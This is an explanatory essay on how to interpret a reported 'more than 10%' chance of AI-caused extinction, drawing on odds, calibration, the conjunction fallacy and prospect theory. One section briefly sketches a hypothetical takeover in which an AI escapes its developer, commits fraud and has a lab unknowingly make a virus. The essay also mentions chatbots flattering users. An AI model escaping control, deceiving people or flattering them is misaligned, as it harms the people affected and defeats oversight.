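# How often unlikely catastrophes happen, and how to judge a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe

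## What nine-to-one odds mean

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting AI far more capable than any human to do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both statements, which he made in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that day. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger also called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

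People who work on AI call such a number a P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Hubinger's claim uses the narrow meaning, in which everyone dies, and covers the next decade. That time window is easy to misstate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

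Flood forecasts and surgeons' warnings before an operation also use percentages like this one. The same arithmetic applies to all of them, and most of it is short.

### Odds and probability

Odds give the same information as a percentage, in the form of a ratio. The odds against an event are the chance that it does not happen divided by the chance that it does. For an event with probability p:

odds against = (1 − p) / p

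A probability of 0.10 gives odds of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, or nine to one against. Dividing one by the odds plus one converts them back to a probability: 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.10. People often forget to add the one. "One in ten" and "ten to one" sound alike, but ten to one against is one chance in eleven, about 9.1%.

| Probability | Odds against |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 in 6 (16.7%) | 5 to 1 |
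| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 |

Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%, so nine to one against is the longest odds that fit the statement. Someone who thought the chance was 20% could have written the same sentence.

The saying that nine-to-one odds usually mean losing is true for whoever has bet on the unlikely outcome, which could be either side. If the odds are nine to one against survival, humanity usually loses. Some people hold a view like this about AI. Shendruk's table of published figures lists the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as above 95%, or odds of more than nineteen to one against survival.

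If the odds are nine to one against disaster, the lower bound of Hubinger's estimate, disaster has a 10% chance of happening and probably won't. A listener who hears "10%" and concludes that disaster is likely has mistaken these odds for odds in favor of disaster.

Nine-to-one odds against a catastrophe mean that it usually won't happen, but they don't measure how large the loss would be if it did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If every flight on an airline had a 10% chance of crashing, nine passengers in ten would land safely, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose about 100 planes daily.

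Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of losing $50 is an expected loss of $5, while the same chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of $30,000. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers reckons that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is a thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. By the same calculation, a 10% risk of extinction has an expected loss of over 800 million lives.

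The figure of 800 million deaths is an average across the forecast's two possible outcomes, in which AI either kills everyone or does not cause extinction. The average is useful for comparing risks, but it doesn't show how much the outcomes differ. A certain loss of a tenth of humanity has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing everyone, yet a person can reasonably dread the second more, since the survivors of the first could rebuild. Deciding what to do also depends on what a precaution costs and how much it lowers the risk.

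### Probability for something that can happen only once

Probabilities are easiest to defend when they come from counting. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The essay *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* cites a 2022 estimate by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the history of large impacts on the moon. He put the chance that an extinction-sized asteroid hits Earth in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is the essay's subject, had put extinction by asteroid at 1 in a million, some 300 times higher. Even an estimate based on counting craters depends on which craters people judge comparable.

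There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Scribner notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give these numbers are reporting a gut feeling. People dispute how much weight such figures deserve for AI, but an older and more basic question is what "10%" could mean for an event that happens once or never.

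On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion in a long series of trials. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a three because threes make up about a sixth of many rolls. Strict frequentists conclude that a single event has no probability. Richard von Mises, the mathematician who worked out a version of this view in the 1920s, held that a death rate applies only to a group of similar people, so it makes no sense to speak of one particular person's probability of dying this year. By that standard, Hubinger's sentence has no meaning. Extinction is an especially hard case for frequentists because nobody would be left to repeat the trial.

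The rival view, usually called Bayesian, treats probability as how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Giving extinction a 10% chance means considering it as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. This view doesn't require a series of similar events, but a person's beliefs must be consistent with one another. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed why in the 1920s and 1930s by treating beliefs as prices for bets. Suppose someone gives a survivable disaster a 10% chance of happening and a 95% chance of not happening. They should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens, and 95 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.05 and pay $1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 5 cents. Following the rules of probability prevents sure losses of this kind. But a consistent person could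 still give extinction a 1%, 10% or 60% chance, which is the main weakness of this view when evidence is scarce.

The essay on Ord's book suggests reading such numbers as a ranking. Ord thinks extinction by asteroid (1 in a million) is much less likely than extinction by climate change (1 in 1,000), and both are far less likely than extinction by AI that isn't aligned with human aims (1 in 10). The order may be informative even if the numbers are off. But a ranking isn't enough to calculate an expected loss, such as Gowers's eight million, because that requires multiplying the probability itself by the number of lives.

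Most people who say that only repeatable events have probabilities would still accept that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow means something, even though tomorrow happens only once. Forecasters make many such forecasts, so an outsider can collect all the days on which a forecaster gave rain a 10% chance and see whether it rained on about one in ten of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Degrees of belief can therefore be checked against frequencies, even when every forecast concerns a different, unrepeatable event.

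It takes many forecasts to check whether someone is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events still has a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen. That chance doesn't fall below 5%, where luck becomes a poor explanation, until 29 such events in a row have failed to happen. A skilled forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

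The check barely works for forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If the decade passes safely, that result favors a skeptic who estimated a 1% risk over someone who estimated 10%, but only by 1.1 to 1, because the skeptic gave safety a 99% chance and the other forecaster gave it 90%. Any evidence that a person's 10% deserves trust has to come from their record on other questions, together with an argument that their skill carries over to this one.

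### Ten risks of 10%

People who face the same risk repeatedly tend either to ignore the repetition or to add the percentages up. Adding ten risks of 10% gives 100%, as if one of them had to come true. The correct method starts from the chance of escape. The chance of escaping one 10% risk is 0.9, and of escaping two independent ones 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For n independent risks of probability p each:

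chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten risks of 10% this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Number of independent 10% risks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

Adding ten 10% risks gives 100%, which means that one event happens on average. Sometimes two or three happen and often none do, so the chance of at least one is below 100%. If the risks are independent, someone who has come through nine of them still faces a 10% risk on the tenth.

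The 65% figure assumes that the ten risks are independent. If one hidden cause decides all ten outcomes together, the chance of at least one is still only 10%. If a ball is hidden in one of ten boxes, each box has a 10% chance of holding it, and opening all ten is certain to find it. The chance that at least one of ten risks of 10% happens can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how they are connected.

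The same formula converts between periods of time. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is 1 − 0.9^(1/10) a year, or about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten comes close because the numbers are small. A risk of 10% a *year* reaches 65% in a decade. Shendruk's slip from 2036 to 2030 would raise the implied yearly risk to about 2.4%.

Two estimates of "one in ten" can also imply very different yearly risks if they cover different periods. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers a century, or about 0.1% a year. Hubinger's covers a decade, so it implies a yearly risk at least ten times as high. At that rate, the total risk over a century would be 65% or more.

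There is no good reason to expect the yearly risk from AI to stay constant. Hubinger called the present risk low and tied the danger to systems that do not yet exist, so on that view the yearly risk starts well under 1% and rises if such systems arrive. A constant rate suits hazards like asteroids, which are no more likely to strike this year than last. For AI, 1.05% a year is useful for comparing forecasts over different periods, but it is a poor guide to the danger in any given year.

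### Fermi's remote possibility

Early in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi disagreed about whether a 10% chance counts as "remote". The best source is *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), in which Leo Szilard, who was in the room, recalls the conversation. Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. He saw at once that the fragments might give off neutrons, that a bomb might follow, and that German scientists should not hear of it. He asked Rabi, who was at Columbia University, to urge Fermi, who had independently had the same idea, to keep it secret.

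Rabi reported back that Fermi had said "Nuts!" The two of them went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emits neutrons when it splits, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it." He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him of a remote possibility of death, meaning 10%, he would get excited about it.

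Rabi did not dispute the number, but he was considering the probability together with the size of the loss, while Fermi had used "remote" for the probability alone. Szilard remembered the same disagreement over the word "conservative". Fermi took it to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking every precaution. The 10% was Fermi's estimate for a physical process, and several more things had to happen before that process could kill anyone.

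Szilard told the story into a tape recorder around 1960, some twenty years later. His editors describe the text as an exact transcription of the tapes, lightly edited, so it is good evidence of what Szilard said but weaker evidence of the exact words Rabi and Fermi used. Later tellings have made the story neater. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, has Fermi reconsider after Rabi's reply and then lose the argument over secrecy. In Szilard's account, he and Fermi continued to disagree. Fermi agreed for a time to hold the Columbia results back, but once a French team had published, the head of the physics department decided that Columbia should publish too, as Fermi had wanted. The same page sensibly notes that a possibility can be remote enough to ignore even if people might die of it, but that 10% is nowhere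 near that remote.

The outcome Fermi had given a 10% chance happened. On March 3, 1939, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons in one afternoon, and Fermi later oversaw the building of the first reactor. This result counts somewhat against Fermi's estimate, since it was five times as probable if the right figure was 50%. But it doesn't show that the estimate was a blunder, or that people should treat other 10% warnings as likely to come true. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times.

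Szilard's success with uranium is no guide to the nine in ten long shots that fail. Before uranium, he suspected that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction and wanted a large mass of it, though it was then very expensive and almost unobtainable. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Beryllium turned out to be stable, and Szilard's suspicion had rested on a wrong published figure for the mass of helium. By December 1938 he had given up on the chain reaction altogether and had written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it. Hardly anyone retells the beryllium story, but a fair count of how often long shots succeed would have to include it.

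## Why stories mislead about unlikely outcomes

In Terry Pratchett's comic Discworld novels, million-to-one chances come up nine times out of ten, and the characters plan accordingly. In *Guards! Guards!* (1989), three watchmen need to hit a dragon in its one weak spot and worry that the shot is too easy. They make the archer stand on one leg with soot on his face to make the odds exactly a million to one against. He misses, and the joke is that they must have miscalculated the odds slightly.

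Readers laugh because they know the rule from serious stories. When a film hero says that a plan will almost certainly fail, the audience knows it will work. Audiences also learn that ignored warnings come true. The mayor in *Jaws* keeps the beaches open, and the shark kills again. In *Terminator 2*, doctors have locked up Sarah Connor, who predicts a war with machines, and she is right. Such films can mislead viewers about a 10% risk of disaster. They may dismiss it because they expect a desperate rescue to work, or treat it as a certainty because they expect the ignored warning to come true.

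### Why writers pick the unlikely ending

Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true. About 100 come true and 900 don't. A screenwriter can do little with the 900. An engineer says the dam may burst, the town moves uphill for a week, the dam holds and everyone goes home. Say that writers make films about 81 of the 100 warnings that came true and only 9 of the 900 that didn't. Audiences then see 90 films about warnings, and the warning comes true in 81 of them, or 90%. Every film could be accurate, yet the odds have gone from nine to one against to nine to one in favor. In general:

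odds in favor, in stories = odds in favor, in life × (share of hits told / share of misses told)

Here writers tell 81% of the hits and 1% of the misses, which multiplies the odds of a hit by 81, from 1/9 to 9. For real million-to-one chances to come up nine times out of ten in stories, as Pratchett has it, writers would have to be nine million times as likely to tell a hit as a miss. A viewer who knew this ratio could divide by it to recover the true odds, but nobody knows it. Invented plots aren't drawn from a set of real cases, so they have no true odds to recover.

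Jason Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 films about AI by their endings. People stop the threat in 81, the machines win in 20, and the other 56 have no AI catastrophe. AI wins in 13% of all the films and loses in 80% of the 101 in which it is a serious threat. This is a hobbyist's rough count. Boyd also gives the number of films as 61, and his totals leave out a category he defines for unresolved threats. The 13% is close to Hubinger's "more than 10%" only by coincidence. Boyd doesn't treat films as forecasts. He attributes the rescues to the needs of storytellers and studios, since total doom is hard to resolve and hard to follow with a sequel.

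There is less evidence that these endings change what viewers believe. The blog post *Does TV affect your view of the world?* quotes two surveys by the psychologist Markus Appel, one with a German sample of 128 people and one with an Austrian sample of 387. People who watched more television fiction believed more strongly that the world is just, while those who watched more television of all kinds were more likely to see it as mean and frightening. Appel measured viewing and beliefs at the same time, so people who already believed the world is just may have chosen to watch more fiction.

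### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the name good-story bias to the tendency to judge futures likely because they would make good stories. He supposes that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, which would make dramatic futures feel familiar and therefore probable. Films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but people may dismiss it as far-fetched simply because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch."

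Bostrom names the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as exceptions. But in Shute's novel, the fallout from a nuclear war takes months to reach Australia, which leaves the characters time for a plot. An extinction that is over before anyone understands it would not leave them that time.

To correct for the bias toward good stories, Bostrom suggests raising the probability we give to dull futures and lowering it for exciting ones. He expects this to shift probability toward the existential risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and possibly to raise the total risk. The total may not rise, because many safe futures are dull too, such as one in which AI turns out to be useful and manageable, like accounting software. Bostrom didn't measure the bias, so his readers have a reason to distrust their intuition but don't know how far to adjust it.

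Yudkowsky expects disaster from AI, but he objects to using films as a starting point. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argues that correcting for happy endings isn't enough, because stories don't contain probabilities at all. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A forecaster who is unsure of the weapon can divide the probability like this, but a novelist has to pick one.

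Yudkowsky thinks people who have watched the *Terminator* films treat them as a precedent, as if the films' nuclear war had happened on some other planet. Few believe they have seen the future, and he notes that viewers didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the films. He once caught himself treating fiction as precedent. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

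He also objects to the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" because it starts from one specific future, which he describes as a 100-bit proposition. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why much of the work of forecasting is gathering enough evidence to justify considering one such future at all, which a film lets people skip.

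### The conjunction fallacy

A story becomes more convincing as its author adds details, but each detail can only make it less likely. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found that people often break this rule when the added detail fits the story, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy.

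In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

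One objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked 60 students which description they would bet on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training helped when the two statements were easy to compare. In one such version, only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. Critics still argue that the everyday meanings of "probable" and "and" explain part of the result, and later researchers have found the effect with Linda but not with every character.

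That criticism doesn't explain the results of a test that used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so it can't win unless the shorter one does too. It looks more likely because it has a larger share of green.

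Tversky and Kahneman also studied how people make forecasts, including forecasts of disasters. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause added.

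| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Cause added | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

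The students answered the flood question and the forecasters answered the other two. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, even though it excluded every break in relations that happened without an invasion.

No single forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Reading about Poland may have reminded some of them of a route to a break in relations that the others had overlooked. In that case the worse mistake was the 0.14% estimate, which was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow that people may overestimate outcomes that fit a good story, underestimate those that don't, or do both. A story can therefore be a good reason to raise an estimate. Anyone who gives the invasion and the break together a 0.47% chance must give the break alone at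 least 0.47%.

People make this mistake less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group can't be larger, because it is part of the first, but 65% of students gave it the higher figure. When the questions asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did.

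### A takeover story, counted

The same method works on a story about AI. Suppose that in 2031 a company's newest model copies itself onto rented servers and makes money through fraud. It pays a laboratory to produce a virus, without telling the staff what it is for, and has couriers release it at a dozen airports. The virus kills everyone. A reader who has followed each step may feel that this story is more likely than the bare statement that AI causes human extinction by 2036.

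Now imagine 10,000 decades that all begin like the present one. The numbers below are invented, starting from a 10% chance of extinction.

| What happens | Decades out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 1,000 |
| It does so with a virus | 300 |
| A laboratory makes the virus unknowingly | 100 |
| The AI had escaped from its developer | 40 |
| It escaped in 2031, and couriers used a dozen airports | 2 |

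The full story has a probability of 0.02%. If the chance of catastrophe in a decade is 10%, then 1,000 of every 10,000 such decades would end in catastrophe, 2 through this story and 998 by other routes. A skeptic can therefore show that the story is very unlikely without giving any reason to lower the 10% estimate. Making the story more vivid doesn't support the estimate either. If no two routes can happen together, the total is the sum of their probabilities, so 500 stories at 0.02% each would make 10%. But every route requires an AI capable of killing everyone, and a low chance of that lowers the total however many stories people invent.

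People also neglect this difference between one route and all routes when they spend money. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) cites an experiment in which business students due to travel to Bangkok offered more for terrorism insurance that covered less. On average, they would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights, and $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The paper also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, and taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

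In Scientific American, a researcher describes how a team examined three ways AI might wipe out humanity: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. The team judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, they thought, some people would most likely survive. Such work is a better test than asking whether a story feels realistic, and it should lower any estimate that relied on nuclear war. It doesn't cover routes nobody has thought of, which Bostrom includes in his own list of dangers as "something unforeseen". If half of a 10% estimate rested on the three routes, and the team had ruled them out completely, about 5% would remain. The half assigned to unforeseen dangers would still need some argument, since anyone can reach any total by adding unnamed dangers.

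### Hollywood on both sides of the AI debate

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, about August 2024), the journalist Timothy Lee argues that predictions of AI doom are too simple, with few characters and one moment that changes everything. He gives the example of *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, in which about six people design, build and run the machine that breaks the German codes, and the breakthrough comes in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and refined their methods over months. Lee thinks it silly to dismiss predictions of doom as science fiction, since talking computers and self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago.

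Lee finds the same simplification in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes how an AI might improve itself far beyond human ability in days or less and then take control of the world. He replies that AI already helps build AI, and that this has been gradual. Meta used its own models in more than 30 places when preparing the training data for Llama 3.1, yet it credited 736 people with helping to create it, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. He also expects many copies of any powerful system to work for different customers, who could use them to defend themselves.

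The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on films, but some have held up better than others. Lee expected AI to write most of the code for its successors within a few years, and at the leading companies it now does. But he also wrote that every powerful system he could think of started afresh after each task or conversation, and companies now sell agents that keep working toward a goal for long periods. A reader who commented on his article argued that self-improvement takes over only once AI has removed the last human bottlenecks, so slow progress before then proves little. Lee also describes other predictions of doom, in which people gradually lose control of billions of AI systems and no single machine takes over. Refuting Bostrom's scenario doesn't refute those, so Lee needs separate arguments against them.

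In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça argue that Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, has a charisma that climate change lacks. Because people can only worry about so much, they say, people may worry too much about AI and too little about the climate. They usefully separate worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows because of a film. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether people worry about it too much.

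Others think the expectation of rescue is what resembles a film plot. Boyd calls AI films "warnings built around wish fulfillment", in which the hero finds the off switch just in time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a smaller AI disaster would alarm everyone into acting. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, they say it's hard to tell whether such events will happen, but people aren't prepared to make full use of them. Their example is chatbots that flatter their users, which were still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky pointed out earlier that detail makes reassurance more convincing too. If someone says that a technology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, prevent its spread and build a perfect defense, each added step makes the plan sound more solid, even though any of the steps could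 fail.

Both sides can be right about the films and still learn nothing about AI from them. Resemblance to a film would be evidence only if screenwriters tended to pick plots that would come true, or plots that wouldn't. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and its screenwriters didn't know what would happen in the 2030s. People whose fear of AI comes from that film should discard the fear as evidence, but this leaves them with no estimate rather than a low one. The same applies to people who are confident because the hero always wins in films. Bostrom's correction applies to intuitions like these, and an estimate based on other evidence doesn't need a further discount for sounding like a film.

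### Removing the plot

A reader can check an estimate by removing the plot, stating the outcome in one plain sentence and asking how often such outcomes occur. In Tversky and Kahneman's flood example, the outcome without the earthquake is that more than 1,000 people drown in a North American flood in a given year. In the hundred years before 1983, this happened at least three times in the United States alone, in the Johnstown flood of 1889, the Galveston hurricane of 1900 and the Okeechobee hurricane of 1928. That is about 3% a year or more, so the 2.2% estimate from students who saw only the flood was, if anything, too low. No California earthquake caused such a flood in that time, so the 3.1% estimate for the version with the earthquake looks much too high.

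Without its plot details, the takeover story becomes "AI kills everyone by 2036," and the rescue story becomes "People notice that AI has become dangerous and stop it in time." Neither has a record to count directly, so the reader has to look for comparable cases, such as other dangerous technologies or other disasters that people tried to prevent after a warning. If an estimate changes sharply when the couriers and airports, or the hero, are removed, the estimate was based partly on the plot.

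## How people misjudge small probabilities

People who ignore films and look only at the number can still misjudge a small probability. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Driving kills more people per mile than flying, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that the switch led to significantly more deaths overall. These travelers gave too much weight to the small risk of another attack on an airliner and too little to the small risk of a highway crash.

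The paper attributes this to the different ways people had learned about the two risks. Most drivers have made thousands of trips without a serious crash, so they act as if crashes hardly ever happen. After a recent disaster, or after reading about a risk, people act as if the risk is greater than it is. Psychologists have measured both errors, mostly with small gambles for money.

### The weight of a 10% loss

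In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people don't multiply a loss by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which researchers work out from the choices people make. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the weight w of an outcome with probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. At a probability of 10%, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930, which add up to 1.134. Raising 1.134 to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200, and 0.204 / 1.200 is 0.170. A 10% chance of a loss therefore has a weight of about 17%.

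| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 77.5% |

A 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. Someone who gives that chance a weight of 17% would pay up to $170 to avoid it. The theory also assumes that a loss ten times as large feels somewhat less than ten times as bad, which lowers that amount to about $134. The estimates come from 25 graduate students, and individuals differ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

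Someone can know that a chance is exactly 10% and still act as if it were 17%, because a decision weight reflects how people act on a probability rather than what they believe it to be. The formula therefore describes how a listener may act after accepting Hubinger's "more than 10%", but it can't show whether that estimate is too high.

The weight people give to a probability changes fastest near zero. Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% halves the expected loss, but the weight falls by only about a third, from 17% to 11%. Eliminating the remaining 5% reduces the expected loss by the same amount but lowers the weight by 11 points, nearly twice as much as the first cut. If people treat AI risk the same way, they will undervalue measures that make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

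Kahneman and Tversky didn't expect the curve to hold for very small chances, writing in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023, with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast) suggests that people mostly treat a tiny chance as zero until someone asks them about it, and then overweight it. If so, asking people for their P(doom) may itself push the answer up.

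### Learning the odds by experience

In most of life, people aren't told the odds and have to learn them from what happens. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared choices made after learning the odds this way with choices made after reading them. In the experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real. Each student faced three of six problems, so each figure below comes from 25 people.

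| Choice | Took the rarer outcome after reading the odds | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 points for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of winning 3 points, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Most students who read about the 10% chance of a loss paid to avoid it, while most of those who sampled took the risk. Students who sampled were also less attracted to the rare win, so in both cases they behaved as if the rare event mattered less.

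One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The median student clicked 15 times in all, or about seven times per button, and someone who clicks seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a 10% event. In the problem with the 10% win, 18 of the 25 students never saw it. Larger samples still lead more people to underestimate a rare event than to overestimate it, even though the average across the group is correct. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, about 285 will see it twice, which is the expected number, while 392 will see it once or never and 323 will see it three times or more.

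The outcomes students happened to draw affected their choices. In the problem with the 10% loss, all 12 students who drew the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, while only 6 of the 13 who drew it at least that often did. Students also gave more weight to later draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Rare events are seldom recent, so this habit also makes people discount them.

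Hertwig and colleagues use the example of parents and doctors who disagree about a vaccine. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after being vaccinated. The doctor knows this figure too, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen one have a seizure. Each has reason to think the other is misjudging the risk.

### The dispute about the cause

The 2004 paper called for separate theories of choice from description and choice from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that one theory was enough. They argued that a student who has never seen a loss with a 10% chance isn't underweighting it, because the student doesn't know it exists. When they reanalyzed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the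 experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory predicted 40% of these students' choices when applied to the true odds, and 63% when applied to their own estimates.

Others, including Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that unlucky samples are only part of the cause. Klingebiel and Zhu propose that people respond to how much they can trust a sample, and a few clicks justify less confidence than a stated probability. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, provides the broadest evidence, pooling more than 70,000 choices. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error had almost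 disappeared.

Telling people the true odds often doesn't correct the mistake, so unlucky samples can't be its only cause. When people who have read the odds choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the sure loss, which overweights the risk. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to favor the gamble, which underweights the risk, even though the stated odds haven't changed.

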